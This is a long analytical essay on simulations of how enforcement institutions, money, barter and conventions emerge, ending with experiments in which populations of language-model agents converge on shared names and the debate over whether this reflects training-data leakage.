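The fund has an advantage over peer punishment because payment is visible. When everybody contributes, there is nobody to punish, so a peer punisher looks the same as a contributor who would never punish. Contributors who never punish can then spread by drift and let free-riders in, as non-punishers did in Axelrod's metanorms game. But a contributor who hasn't paid into the fund stands out even when there are no free-riders. In a group with four fund-payers, this contributor would earn 2 without a fine, more than the 1.3 each member earns when everyone pays into the fund. The fine reduces the contributor's earnings to −0.8.

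In exchange for this stability, fund-payers earn only 1.3 each, while peer punishers with nobody to punish earn 2. The village likewise has to pay Rosa's wages even in a year when nobody steals water.

Sigmund and colleagues also removed the option of staying out, and free-riders took over under either form of punishment. When most agents are free-riders, they earn about 0, so loners, who earn 1, spread. Once most agents stay out, the few who join play in small groups, where some contributors or punishers happen to meet each other, do well and attract imitators. Without loners, this recovery can't start. This limits what the model can explain, since a household can decline to join a fishing trip more easily than it can stop using the village's only channel.

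Sigmund and colleagues conclude that institutions can emerge spontaneously among self-interested individuals. But their program starts with a fund whose fee, fines and rule about who must pay them are already set, and only support for the fund emerges. They acknowledge that they did not specify how people set up such a fund or "who guards the guardians".

### Agents who set their own rules

Sigmund and colleagues' agents can choose whether to join the fund, but they cannot change its fee. In *How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies*, Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2016) treat the ability to make such changes as what distinguishes an institution. They separate a political game, in which people negotiate rules, from an economic game, in which people act under those rules and get the payoffs. The villagers play the political game perhaps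 once in several years, when they meet to set the fine for stealing water, and the economic game every night. In Diau's framework, by contrast, only the designer can make or change the rules.

The meeting also has rules, such as who may speak and whether a majority is enough. Powers and colleagues accept that an earlier game may have set these rules, and that a still earlier game may have set the rules of that one. They trace these games back to the constraints of the physical world. Hodgson doubts that anyone can start there.

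One argument is that negotiation makes up for weaknesses in reciprocity. People who act separately may get stuck in one of reciprocity's many poor equilibria, but if they talk, they can agree to move to a better one. Rules can also make the future matter more. In the Italian Alps between 1200 and 1800, most villages came to require a majority vote before anyone could buy or sell rights to the common land. This tied families to the village, so they had reason to care about how others would treat them later. A rule that gives a guard part of each fine also lets her punish people without making a sacrifice.

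The 2016 paper makes this argument in words, but Powers and colleagues later simulated a version of the political game. The simulation begins with 50 patches of land that each support about 20 people. Everyone starts as a loner, and mutation then produces cooperators and defectors. Both take part in a group, but only cooperators contribute to a common product. The group spends a share p of the product on punishing defectors and the rest on technology, such as irrigation, that lets the land support more people.

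With the baseline values, contributing costs an agent 0.1 and adds 0.9 to the common product. Cooperating pays better than defecting if

0.9 × p × (number of cooperators / number of defectors) > 0.1

When half the group defects, p must be above 11 per cent. When only one member in ten defects, a little over 1 per cent is enough, because the group has more to spend and fewer people to punish.

The agents choose p by talking. Each starts with a preferred share and has a level of influence between 0 and 1. One agent speaks at a time, usually one of the more influential, and up to 30 others listen. Each listener closes a fraction of the gap between its opinion and the speaker's. That fraction equals the speaker's influence minus the listener's, with a minimum of 1 per cent. For example, if a speaker with an influence of 0.9 wants to spend 20 per cent, a listener with an influence of 0.4 who wanted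 40 per cent moves to 30 per cent. The talks end when the opinions are close enough together. Every round of talking lowers the expected number of offspring of everyone in the group, because it takes time away from farming.

Groups with working rules formed and grew, and in each of them a few agents became much more influential than the rest. To test whether this inequality mattered, Powers and colleagues gave every agent the same fixed level of influence. The rate of cooperation fell from 91 per cent to 14 per cent, and the average size a group could support fell from 147 to 28. In a large group of equals, agents took so long to reach agreement that having rules was hardly worth it.

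Giving leaders too much power was also harmful. When the agents had to reach very close agreement, the talks went on until nearly all of them had adopted the leaders' views. The other agents' preferences then had little effect and drifted at random, groups spent too little on punishment, and cooperation failed. When loose agreement was enough, groups cooperated without leaders.

This model generates more of an institution than the fund model does. The share spent on punishment, the willingness to join and the unequal influence all emerge from the simulation. The modellers specify in advance how the agents reach agreement, the single question they decide, and that their decisions take effect. The agents cannot ignore a group decision, and they cannot propose a guard, so the simulation generates a rule but no office.

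It also gives negotiation a smaller role than the 2016 paper would suggest. Agents compromise during the talks but pass their original preferences on to their offspring. Better rules spread mainly because successful groups grow and send out more migrants, who take their preferences with them. Powers and colleagues had criticised other theorists for relying on slow competition between groups, yet the spread of better rules here depends largely on such competition.

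### What keeps the guard honest

In both simulations, punishment happens automatically once somebody has paid for it. A real guard might take bribes or fine people she dislikes, and if the village appoints an inspector to watch her, the inspector will need oversight too.

Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2024), in *The social leverage effect*, suggest a way to stop this series. In their example, villages in rural Japan hired "detectives" to protect communal forests. Villagers were strongly tempted to cut too much wood, and it was hard to see who did. A detective who abused the job was easier to spot and would lose a good reputation. Concern for reputation can therefore be too weak to protect the forest directly but strong enough to keep the detective honest, and the detective then protects the forest.

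In their model, a person sometimes has to decide whether to repay someone's trust, and at other times whether to contribute to the institution. Doing the detective's job faithfully would count as a contribution. Others may observe the choice and use it to decide whether to trust the person next time. People differ in patience, a number δ between 0 and 1 that measures how much they value the next round compared with this one. Without the institution, a person repays trust only if

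δ ≥ c / (p × q × r)

where c is the cost of repaying, p the chance that others see it, q the chance of being in a trust situation in the next round, and r the value of being trusted. (This is the most favourable case, in which nobody trusts a person without a record.) Lie-Panis and colleagues set p at 0.25, q at 0.5 and r at 2. If repaying costs 0.3, δ would have to be at least 1.2, which is impossible, so nobody repays.

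Contributing costs 0.1, a third as much as repaying trust, and others see it three times as often. By the same formula, a person needs a patience of about 0.13 to contribute, so most people do. An efficient institution turns each unit it receives into three units of incentives, half for fines and half for monitoring. If everybody contributes, the fine for cheating is 0.15 and the chance of being seen in a trust situation rises from 0.25 to 0.75. A person then needs a patience of only about 0.22 to repay trust.

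The effect depends on the institution's efficiency. An institution that produced a third of a unit of incentives for each unit it received made very little difference. Where people were patient and cooperation was already easy, even an efficient institution slightly lowered average payoffs, because people were contributing to enforcement they did not need.

Lie-Panis and colleagues derive people's support for the institution, but they assume the mechanism that turns contributions into monitoring and fines. They also assume that contributing always requires less sacrifice than repaying trust and is easier to observe. That is plausible for a guard whom the whole village can watch, but less so for an official who takes bribes in private. If dishonesty in office were as hard to detect as stealing wood, the institution would provide no leverage. Because they analyse equilibria and do not run a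 simulation, they show that an honest guard can last, but not how a village would first get one.

### Does enforcement need a state?

Hodgson thinks that writers who study how institutions arise by themselves pay too much attention to a special case, conventions that hardly need enforcing, such as the rule of the road. Explaining how people came to drive on the left doesn't explain how they came to respect contracts and property rights, which people often gain by violating.

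Hodgson treats property as more than possession. The economist Armen Alchian defined a person's property rights in a thing as the probability that their decisions about its use will take effect. Hodgson objects that, under this definition, a thief who gets away with a ladder acquires a substantial property right in it. The ladder remains its owner's only if other people recognise the owner's claim and somebody settles disputes about it and enforces the result.

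In the historical examples of traders who enforced contracts without a state, the traders either were few enough to recognise a cheat or punished a cheat's whole family or ethnic group. Hodgson doubts that such methods would work among large numbers of people who are responsible only for their own acts. He concludes that contract and property in complex societies need enforcement by a third party, such as the state. But a state strong enough to protect property can also seize it, so owners need the state's power to be limited.

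Rosa is also a third party, and the village did not need a state to appoint her. But she works among 31 households that know each other, while Hodgson's claim is about much larger societies. Trade among strangers from different countries would be a better test of it.

### The law merchant

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, model such trade. They had in mind the fairs of Champagne in medieval France, where merchants from distant places might seldom meet the same partner twice. The "law merchant" in their model is a judge who keeps records but cannot force anybody to do anything. A deal goes as follows:

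1. Each trader pays the judge a fee to find out whether the other has failed to pay an earlier judgment.
2. If neither has, they trade, and either of them may cheat.
3. A trader who has been cheated can pay to bring a complaint, but only if they made the enquiry in step 1.
4. The judge orders the cheat to pay compensation.
5. If the cheat doesn't pay, the judge records this, and future partners will find out.

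Milgrom and colleagues point out that the system has to get traders to do several costly things, including paying for information, giving evidence and paying judgments. Traders make enquiries because they would otherwise lose the right to complain. They complain because the compensation is worth more than the complaint costs, and they pay judgments to protect their future trade.

Suppose an honest deal is worth 1 to each trader, an enquiry costs 0.1, and after each deal a trader has probability w of making another. A trader with a clean record can expect 0.9 × w/(1 − w) from future deals. At w = 0.9 this is 8.1, so a trader who owes 3 will pay. At w = 0.7 it is only 2.1, so the trader will leave without paying. The judge doesn't need force to collect a debt of 3 as long as w is above about 0.77.

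The model explains why merchants obey the judge, but it assumes that the judge's office already exists. It also assumes that the judge reaches correct verdicts, that the merchants all know where to enquire, agree on what counts as cheating and own the goods they bring, and that a cheat can't come back under another name.

The model only partly answers Hodgson. It shows that a third party can do its job without soldiers or police, and Hodgson had left open whether an institution other than the state could do that job. But the judge is still a third party, so the model doesn't show that traders can manage without one. The judge also has power only over people who want to go on trading. A thief who steals cloth from a merchant's cart and never visits a fair has no record to protect, so the model doesn't explain how property could be secure without force.

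The history is also in dispute. *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, a 2025 review by Nicholas Almendares, mentions research that casts doubt on whether the law merchant ever existed as a legal code. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced merchants' contracts at the fairs, and that the fairs' success and decline depended on the policies of the public authorities. If they are right, the model still shows that a judge without force could sustain trade, but the fairs themselves are evidence for Hodgson's view.

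## Money and markets

The merchants in Milgrom and colleagues' model come to the fair with goods to sell and a means of paying the judge. The household that rents out six ladders also needs customers who can pay. To explain where payment comes from, a modeller has to separate three things that usually occur together in a market:

- An exchange happens when two people each give something up in return for what the other gives.
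- A price is the rate at which people exchange one thing for another.
- Money is anything that people accept mainly because they expect to pass it on.

Exchange, prices and money are different things, and a model can generate one of them while assuming the others. Two neighbours who swap a saw for a hammer have made an exchange, even if the village has no going rate for saws. If everybody gives a dozen eggs for a cheese and then eats what they get instead of trading it on, the village has a price but no money.

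### How a good becomes money

Suppose a weaver makes cloth and wants salt, a fisher catches fish and wants cloth, and a salter makes salt and wants fish. No two of them can make a swap that suits both. The fisher, for example, wants the weaver's cloth, but he has no use for her fish. They can all get what they want if the fisher trades her fish to the salter for salt and then trades the salt to the weaver for cloth. She accepts the salt only because she expects the weaver to take it, so she is using it as money.

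Carl Menger argued in 1871 that a society can arrive at one money without anyone planning it. Suppose a potter can sell her pots for salt, cloth or dried fish, and each day she meets one person who has something she wants. At first, people accept only what they will use themselves. Four sellers in ten will take salt, three will take cloth and two will take fish. On average she will wait 2.5 days to spend salt, 3.3 days to spend cloth and 5 days to spend fish, so she should ask for salt even if she has plenty at home.

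If a third of the sellers who used to refuse salt notice the same thing, six sellers in ten will accept it and the wait will fall to 1.7 days. The remaining sellers will then have a better reason to accept salt than the potter had. According to Hodgson and Knudsen, people choose a money for its convenience, which itself comes from people choosing it.

Menger's process starts among people who already own goods and swap them, so it explains money but not exchange. It also leaves people's wants unchanged. Hodgson and Knudsen contrast this with the economist Wesley Mitchell's view that using money changes how people think and even what they consider good or beautiful.

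### Three goods and three kinds of trader

In 1989 the economists Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright built a formal model of traders like the weaver, the fisher and the salter. In the model, as Duffy (2000) describes it in *Learning to Speculate*, there are equal numbers of each kind of trader, and everyone holds exactly one item. Storing salt costs the least and storing fish the most. In every period the traders meet in random pairs and swap items if both agree. Anyone who gets the good they want consumes it and makes a new item of their own product.

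The fisher has an easy choice. Salt is cheaper to store than fish, and weavers want it, so she should accept it. The weaver's choice is harder, because he has to decide whether to swap his cloth for fish, which he doesn't want and which costs more to keep. If he keeps the cloth, he can get salt only from a fisher who already holds some. When half the fishers do, his chance at the next meeting is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. If he holds fish, he can get salt from any salter, so his chance is 1/3. He should accept the fish if

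(cost of storing fish) − (cost of storing cloth) < (1/3 − 1/6) × β × u

where u is the value of getting the salt and β is how much he values the next period compared with this one. In Duffy's version u is 1, β is 0.9, and storage costs 0.04 for cloth and 0.09 for fish. The right-hand side is 0.15 and the extra cost is 0.05, so the weaver should take the fish. If all weavers do this, more fishers end up holding salt and the advantage of fish shrinks to about 0.12, which is still enough.

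Economists call a trader's strategy "speculative" if the trader accepts a good that costs more to store because it is easier to pass on. A trader with a "fundamental" strategy accepts an unwanted good only if it is cheaper to store. The speculative strategy tests Menger's idea better, because storage costs alone would lead people to prefer salt.

Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent (1990), in *Money as a Medium of Exchange*, put 150 artificial agents into this economy. The agents choose among if–then rules, such as "if I hold cloth and my partner holds fish, offer to swap", by following the strongest rule that fits the situation. Rules that lead to good results gain strength, and some of that strength goes to the rules that set up the situation.

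When the fundamental strategy was best for everyone, the agents learned it and salt became money. When consumption was made valuable enough that weavers should have speculated, they offered their cloth for fish but then ate the fish instead of holding it. They gained nothing from eating it and had to make more cloth, but their rules for eating were too general to distinguish between goods. Marimon and colleagues call the results for this economy "fairly inconclusive".

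They also gave 48 agents one token each. The tokens had no use of their own, since agents could not eat them, and were free to store. The agents quickly learned to accept them in trade. In another version, salt cost almost nothing to store and the economy did not settle, probably because salt was too good a substitute. *Money, inflation tax, and trading behavior* (Babutsidze, Bonetto and colleagues, 2025) finds equilibria of the Kiyotaki–Wright model in which money has a use but not everyone accepts it.

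The agents' failure to speculate depends partly on how they learn. With a different learning method, 25 of 30 runs of the same economy reached the speculative outcome. Duffy also reports that up to 89 per cent of runs reached it when Erdem Başçı let agents imitate each other and lowered the cost of storing fish.

People hesitate to speculate too. In *Emergence of Money as a Medium of Exchange*, Ochs and Duffy (1999) paid volunteers to play the traders. The table shows how often people in five sessions offered each swap when speculation was the weaver's best strategy. It also shows the results for artificial agents that Duffy later designed to learn in a similar way.

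| Swap offered | Equilibrium | People, first half → second half | Artificial agents, first half → second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver offers cloth for fish | 100% | 23% → 37% | 19% → 32% |
| Fisher offers fish for salt | 100% | 95% → 96% | 77% → 99% |
| Salter offers salt for cloth | 0% | 20% → 16% | 22% → 4% |

The fishers almost always accepted salt, so a medium of exchange emerged. The weavers mostly turned down fish, and Ochs and Duffy conclude that people mainly repeated what had worked for them before rather than choosing the goods that would be easiest to pass on.

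This counts against Menger only if his traders have to work out in advance which good will sell best, but they could also learn it from experience. In *Origin of Money*, a simulation built on the same model, a good's acceptance begins to grow as agents succeed in passing it on. Duffy's later simulations fit this explanation. When there were more salters, which gave weavers more chances to see the benefit of accepting fish, the artificial weavers offered cloth for fish 67 per cent of the time in the second half. People in a new experiment behaved roughly as the simulations had predicted.

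The larger problem is that the model leaves little to emerge from the agents' behavior. No two traders ever have what each other wants, so nobody can consume anything unless somebody accepts a good they don't want. The exchange rate is fixed at one for one, and the agents determine only which good or goods serve as money.

### An economy of shops

Howitt and Clower (2000) point out in *The Emergence of Economic Organization* that people rarely look for a stranger whose wants match theirs. They go to a shop, and the shopkeeper decides what to accept as payment. Howitt and Clower therefore use a simulation to study which shops survive.

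It has ten goods and 2,160 people. Each person makes one unit of one good every week and wants one of the other nine, with 24 people for each combination. The simulation begins with no shops and works like this:

1. People can trade only through shops. A shop deals in exactly two goods, and nobody can be a regular customer of more than two shops.
2. Now and then somebody has an idea for a shop that would deal in the good they make and the good they want. They ask four possible customers, and open if at least one on each side would come.
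3. People sometimes look for better shops, partly by asking others who make or want the same good.
4. Each shop posts prices that should cover its overheads and leave something for the owner. A shop that makes a loss has a 1 per cent chance of closing each week.

For example, a shop that expects to take in 100 units each of salt and cloth might need 10 units of cloth for overheads and want 5 for its owner. That leaves 85 units of cloth to pay for the salt, so it offers 0.85 units of cloth per unit of salt. If fewer people bring cloth than it expected, it lowers its offer.

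One good tends to become money because a shop's overheads are the same however few customers it has. Suppose most shops already deal in gold. A shop that trades apples for gold can attract all 216 people who make apples and all 216 who want them, because they can use gold to deal with the other shops. A shop that trades apples for oranges appeals mainly to the 48 people who make one and want the other, so it will probably fail. With a single money, nine shops can serve everyone, while direct barter would need 45, one for each pair of goods.

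Howitt and Clower ran the program 6,000 times for up to 400 simulated years, with 500 runs at each of 12 levels of overheads. The table shows some of the results. An economy counts as developed once nearly everyone can trade.

| Overhead level | Runs that developed | Developed runs with one money | Average years to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 3% | 131 |
| 2 | 81% | 99.8% | 93 |
| 8 | 99% | 100% | 42 |
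| 14 | 100% | 100% | 12 |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 28 |
| 22 | 26% | 100% | 203 |

The top row shows the effect of removing overheads. Without them, people still trade but rarely settle on one money. When overheads are low, the economy can get stuck with two or more rival moneys because small shops that serve few people can survive for a long time. At the highest level of overheads, a shop that deals in the most expensive good would need 198 of the 216 units made each week to stay open.

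Which good becomes money depends partly on chance. The good with the lowest overheads became money in 83 per cent of the runs that produced one, and a good with higher overheads did in the rest. When a good was twice as common and twice as many people wanted it, the share of such runs in which it became money rose from 14 to 60 per cent. Howitt and Clower also merged two economies that already had different moneys. The money with lower overheads replaced the other in at least 96 per cent of the cases where a single money emerged, which may help explain why convenient moneys have tended to replace inconvenient ones.

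Howitt and Clower's program derives money much better than the three-good model does, because it also generates the prices and the pattern of shops. It assumes that shops' offers are binding, that owners honour them even at a loss, and that customers never rob a shop or take its goods without handing over their own in return, though Howitt and Clower say that it starts with none of the institutions that support exchange. Letting each person trade with at most two shops also helps a single money emerge, because it rules out longer chains of trades.

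### Agents who learn to barter

Howitt and Clower's agents can trade from the start. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents could learn to trade. They trained 16 neural networks in a simulated landscape with apple and banana trees. The agents differed in which fruit they preferred and how well they could harvest each. They acted at random at first, and each learned only from its own rewards, such as the reward for eating.

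The agents learned to harvest fruit, find partners and barter. When Johanson and colleagues made a fruit scarcer or more desirable, prices, measured in apples per banana, mostly moved as economics textbooks predict. Prices also differed between regions with many apples and regions with few. Some agents then became merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and carrying it to where it was expensive. No fruit became money, though the researchers think one might in future work.

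All this depended on a trading system built into the environment. An agent could offer, say, one apple for one banana, and if a nearby agent had made a matching offer, the program swapped the fruit. When the researchers replaced these offers with actions for dropping an item or giving it away, the agents did not learn to trade. An agent gains nothing by giving fruit to another that hasn't yet learned to give something back, so neither starts giving.

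These agents didn't solve the problem of starting reciprocity. Other agents might, especially if they dealt with the same partner many times and remembered what happened. But the result counts against the assumption that capable learners will discover mutual giving by themselves.

### What a guaranteed swap leaves out

In the donation game, each player is tempted to take the other's help and give nothing. In the models of barter and money, players can't do this because the program carries out the swaps. They can only swap or not swap, and swapping is better for both. These models therefore assume the cooperation that models of reciprocity are supposed to produce.

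| Model | Supplied by the modeller | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Marimon and colleagues | Secure possession, guaranteed swaps at one for one, wants that never match | Which goods serve as money |
| Howitt and Clower | Secure possession, binding offers, shops as the only way to trade, a rule for setting prices | Which shops survive, their prices, and usually one money |
| Johanson and colleagues | Secure possession, guaranteed swaps, a way to make offers | Production, barter, local prices and merchants |

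The guaranteed swap is the less troubling of the two assumptions that all these models share. Two strangers can swap items without a court or a shared language if each holds on to their own item until the other lets go. This works for apples and knives, but not for a day's work or a week's use of a ladder.

Secure possession is harder to do without. Holding on to an item doesn't help if the stronger trader can take both. Johanson and colleagues use their agents to show how prices can emerge once possession is secure. They acknowledge that real trade relies on conventions and institutions such as private property, and that they set aside how these arise.

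### Gifts and debts before barter

Many anthropologists reject the idea that early societies bartered. Marcel Mauss, in his study of gift-giving, described obligations to give, to accept and to give in return. Marshall Sahlins distinguished open-ended giving among close relatives, delayed but equal returns among peers, and opportunism towards strangers. David Graeber popularized the case against early barter in a 2011 book on the history of debt. On this view, a villager could get shoes from a shoemaker who didn't want her eggs, because everyone would remember that she owed him something.

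Baker (2014) says in *The Implausibility of the Barter Narrative & Credit Money in Ancient Babylon* that there is virtually no historical evidence that money arose from the inconvenience of barter. The paper models four merchants for whom credit arranged by a middleman displaces barter. But Baker concedes that barter may sometimes have played a part, since people have used so many kinds of primitive money in such different ways.

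The economic argument for barter can still be made for trade between tribes. An article on the website Brewminate accepts that members of a small tribe would have kept informal debts with each other, but argues that people from different tribes could not rely on trust, so they had to swap goods on the spot. As trade between tribes grew, people could specialise, and money became more useful. Sahlins's distinction between relatives, peers and strangers fits this account fairly well.

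Each starting point depends on something it doesn't explain. Menger's traders need secure possession and a way to swap, though they don't have to trust anybody's promise, because salt is useful even if no one else accepts it. If neighbours keep debts instead, they don't have to swap at the same moment, but they need a reason to repay.

### Finance as reciprocity

Diau takes the side of gifts and debts. Diau (2025), in *Finance as Extended Biology*, describes trade as the simplest form of reciprocity, in which both sides give at once, and derives four financial practices by changing the conditions:

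- Credit is reciprocity with a delay.
- Insurance is reciprocity under risk, where people help those in trouble and expect the same in return.
- Exchange with tokens is indirect reciprocity, with an object to keep track of who has helped.
- Investment is giving now in the hope of a larger return later.

The description of trade as reciprocity is doubtful, because two strangers who swap an apple for a knife on the spot don't need to recognise each other or expect a favour later.

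Credit fits the scheme best. Suppose a household gives up 1 now for a favour worth 3 from a neighbour later, and after each round the two have a 90 per cent chance of continuing to deal. If the neighbour always repays while they are still dealing, the household gains on average as long as repayment takes no more than ten rounds. The expected repayment is about 1.05 after ten rounds (3 × 0.9¹⁰) and about 0.94 after eleven (3 × 0.9¹¹).

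Reciprocity explains insurance less well. Diau suggests that agents count each partner's helpful and unhelpful acts and stop cooperating with those whose balance stays negative. A family whose cow has died might need milk all year and have nothing to give. Its neighbours would then stop cooperating with it just when insurance should help. To prevent this, the neighbours have to distinguish people who can't help from people who won't. Diau cites a simulation of Maasai herders in which giving according to need improves the group's survival, but those herders already have a norm of giving.

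Investment again requires assuming ownership. A household that spends a month building a mill can charge its neighbours only if it can stop them from using it for free. Otherwise, it has to rely on their gratitude for any return.

Diau proposes ways to detect all four practices in a simulation's records, but has not run a simulation. Credit, for instance, would appear as help that is returned after a delay. Finding this pattern would show that credit occurred, but not that reciprocity caused it. A modeller could test the cause by erasing the agents' memories of their partners and seeing whether lending stops.

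### An IOU in three hands

Tokens are the hardest case because they are meant to work between people who have never helped each other. Suppose Iris borrows Jonas's ladder for a week and gives him a note promising a day's work to whoever holds it. Jonas gives the note to Kofi for a basket of eggs. Kofi gives it to Lena for mending his boots. Lena then asks Iris for the day's work.

Iris has already used the ladder, and Lena has never done anything for her. If refusing the work would spare Iris effort worth 2 to her and lose her only Lena's future help, worth perhaps 1, she will refuse. She will do the work if refusing would make all 30 of her neighbours stop dealing with her, at a loss of 1 each.

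If Lena would give up 2 by mending the boots and gain 3 from a day's work, she should accept the note only if she thinks the chance that Iris will honour it is above two thirds. Kofi can take the note without knowing much about Iris if he is confident that Lena will accept it. But if Lena doubts Iris, he may not be able to use it.

Lena might trust Iris for several reasons. The two might deal with each other often enough for direct reciprocity to work. News of a broken promise might spread, but this works only if villagers gossip and agree that Iris owes the work to Lena and not only to Jonas. Or a third party, such as a court, might enforce the debt.

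Merchants found another solution in bills of exchange, which were written orders to pay that could pass from person to person. Each person who signed a bill and passed it on became liable if the debtor didn't pay. In the village, Lena would claim payment from Kofi, Kofi from Jonas and Jonas from Iris, so each claim would be between two people who had dealt with each other. Direct reciprocity could support this, but only over short chains. If each person has a 90 per cent chance of paying, all three will pay 73 per cent of the time, but everyone in a chain of ten will pay only 35 per cent of the time.

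Diau writes elsewhere that institutions such as money and debt might require more than reciprocity, which comes close to admitting the difficulty. On this account, trust in money is confidence that a system will keep working, and that confidence rests partly on enforcement. Diau's explanation of large-scale money therefore relies on the institutions that reciprocity was supposed to produce.

In much economic theory, money is a crude way of keeping track of what people have done, so a public record should work at least as well. Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2015) tested this in an experiment, reported in *Money is more than memory*, and found evidence that tokens do more than record favours.

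### Which came first?

Dates alone can't settle whether states created money, because a state or temple can set a unit of account without minting coins. Howitt and Clower take the dates as a refutation of the theory that states created money, noting that people used money by 2000 BC, while the earliest evidence of government coins is from about 625 BC. But Baker's example of an economy organised around credit, Babylon between about 2000 and 1600 BC, also predates those coins.

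Historians could look at which practices appeared first. If people counted debts in silver before silver often changed hands, that would support the view that money began with debt. If a useful good circulated among strangers before anyone reckoned debts in it, that would support Menger's account. Written records are biased towards debts, because people have little reason to write down a swap that is completed on the spot. The lack of documents about barter is therefore weaker evidence that barter was rare than it seems.

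Anthropologists could also compare how the same people deal with neighbours and with outsiders. If those people keep debts with neighbours and barter with outsiders, as the narrower argument for barter predicts, each side would be right about one kind of relationship. This would not show which practice gave rise to money.

Experiments give some evidence about the step from gifts to tokens. In one by Duffy and Daniela Puzzello, described in Economist Writing Every Day's *John Duffy Experiments and Crypto* (2021), people could in theory have reached the best outcome through gifts alone, but they included worthless tokens in 80 to 100 per cent of their proposals and did better with tokens than without. Jiang, Norman and colleagues found in *Is Money Essential?* that such tokens raise output and welfare only where accepting them can be an equilibrium.

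Duffy and Puzzello, in *Experimental Evidence on the Essentiality and Neutrality of Money*, found that tokens helped groups that had them from the start, but not groups that had already traded without them. This casts doubt on the idea that tokens grow easily out of an established practice of giving. However, all these volunteers had used money throughout their lives, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how people who had never seen money would act. The same is true of the prisoners of war who used cigarettes as money in the Second World War.

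A simulation could avoid this problem by letting agents give, swap, promise, break promises and steal, without a program that completes their swaps for them. The modeller would vary how often the same partners meet again and record whether debts or barter appear first, and which of them leads to money, meaning something agents accept in order to pass it on. If debts came first among regular partners and barter among strangers, the origin of money would depend on whom people mostly dealt with. If the agents mostly stole from each other, neither Menger nor Graeber would have the right starting point, and the modeller would have to explain property first.

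## Language-model agents: emergence or inheritance

Suppose each household in the tool-lending village runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of human writing to predict how a text continues. The modeller tells the households what tools they own and lets them decide what to do. They will probably lend the ladder, return it within a few days and apologise if it is late. The modeller wrote no rule about returning things, but the model learned from countless stories, letters and contracts in which people return what they borrow.

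The volunteers in the experiments on money posed a similar problem, since they had used money all their lives. With language models, the problem affects the microspecification itself, because an agent's rules include everything it learned in training, which nobody can list. When such agents follow a norm or agree on a price, the norm or price may have emerged from their interactions, or the model may have learned it in training. In the second case, the modeller has built it into the simulation without stating it.

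### Agreeing on a letter

The best-known experiment of this kind is a naming game. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired agents at random from a population of 24 and had each agent pick one of ten letters as a name. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five meetings and an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt described a game with one other player and did not mention a population, so nothing rewarded agreement across the group.

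This is the narrow-lane game with ten letters to choose from instead of two sides of the road. Populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on three versions of Meta's Llama each settled on a single letter. Populations of 200 agents and populations choosing from 26 letters did too.

Some letters won more often than others. With the whole alphabet available, populations settled on A, because individual agents strongly preferred it from the start. A preference could also develop among agents that started with none. The table shows how often an agent running on Llama 3.1 chose M when the only options were Q and M.

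| What happened in the agent's earlier meetings | Chance of choosing M |
|---|---|
| No earlier meetings | 51% |
| It played Q and its partner played M | 95% |
| It played M and its partner played Q | 0.5% |
| It played M, then Q, and failed both times | 85% |
| It played Q, then M, and failed both times | 55% |

If the agent treated the letters alike, the second and third rows would add up to 100 per cent, and so would the last two. The second and third rows nearly do, but the last two add up to 140 per cent. Across the eight most likely histories, the average chance of choosing M is 56 per cent by the third meeting. Agents then meet M more often, which makes them still more likely to choose it.

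Flint Ashery and colleagues could also displace an established letter by adding enough agents that always played the other one. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the population, depending on the model and the letter.

### Had the models seen the game before?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise two objections. The first is that it is trivial that agents go on using a name after they match, because the simulation's code makes them keep only the name that worked.

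Their second objection applies to nearly every simulation with language models. The models have probably learned from the research literature on conventions, so the agents may be reproducing its results. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a choice that has worked. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the game would converge. When the agents agree on a letter, an observer therefore can't tell whether they are organising themselves or reproducing what they have learned about such games.

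Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer with several points:

- The rule about keeping a successful name is a standard part of the naming game, and it works only within a pair. They wanted to know how pairs that have agreed on different names come to share one.
- The models expect a single opponent. When the researchers asked whether the game involved one other player or a whole population, every model they tested answered one player. Its prediction of convergence is therefore about two players and not 24.
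- If agents locked in to the first name that worked, as the models recommend, agreement across the population would become harder, because different pairs start with different names.
- All the letters are equally good, so an agent that recognises the game still doesn't know which letter to choose.
- Agents acting out a script would ignore a stubborn minority, but minorities did overturn established letters. Some Llama 3.1 populations even abandoned the weaker letter without any minority.
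- The preferences that develop during play differ between models, and general knowledge of coordination games does not explain them.

Simple arithmetic supports the third point. In the game with Q and M, agents repeated a name 99.4 per cent of the time when it had just worked, and switched 97.3 per cent of the time when it had just failed. If they did both without exception, a failed meeting would only make the two agents swap letters, and a population with 12 users of each letter would stay evenly split for ever. Agreement therefore depends on the exceptions and on how agents respond to longer histories, which the models did not mention when asked about the game.

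The reply shows fairly convincingly that the agents did not recall the outcome. It doesn't show, and hardly tries to show, that they worked out how to behave without help from their training. It suggests that an agent would naturally infer that it should repeat what works. Hodgson and Knudsen programmed their drivers with a tendency to follow other cars, and here training has supplied a similar tendency. In both cases, agents already inclined to coordinate develop a shared convention during the run. Neither simulation explains that inclination, which is harder to describe in language models.

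The training-data objection is stronger for games with a well-known answer. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. When Flint Ashery and colleagues informally asked models how they played it, most of the replies described relying on the literature.

### When every run ends with the same word

Chance has less influence in larger populations. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, repeated the game with four models and eleven pairs of words, using one pair at a time. Running a language model for every meeting would cost too much, so they recorded each model's word probabilities once for every possible situation. An agent that remembers up to five meetings can be in (4⁶ − 1)/3, or 1,365, situations. Each simulated agent then looked up the probabilities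 for its situation and used them to choose a word at random.

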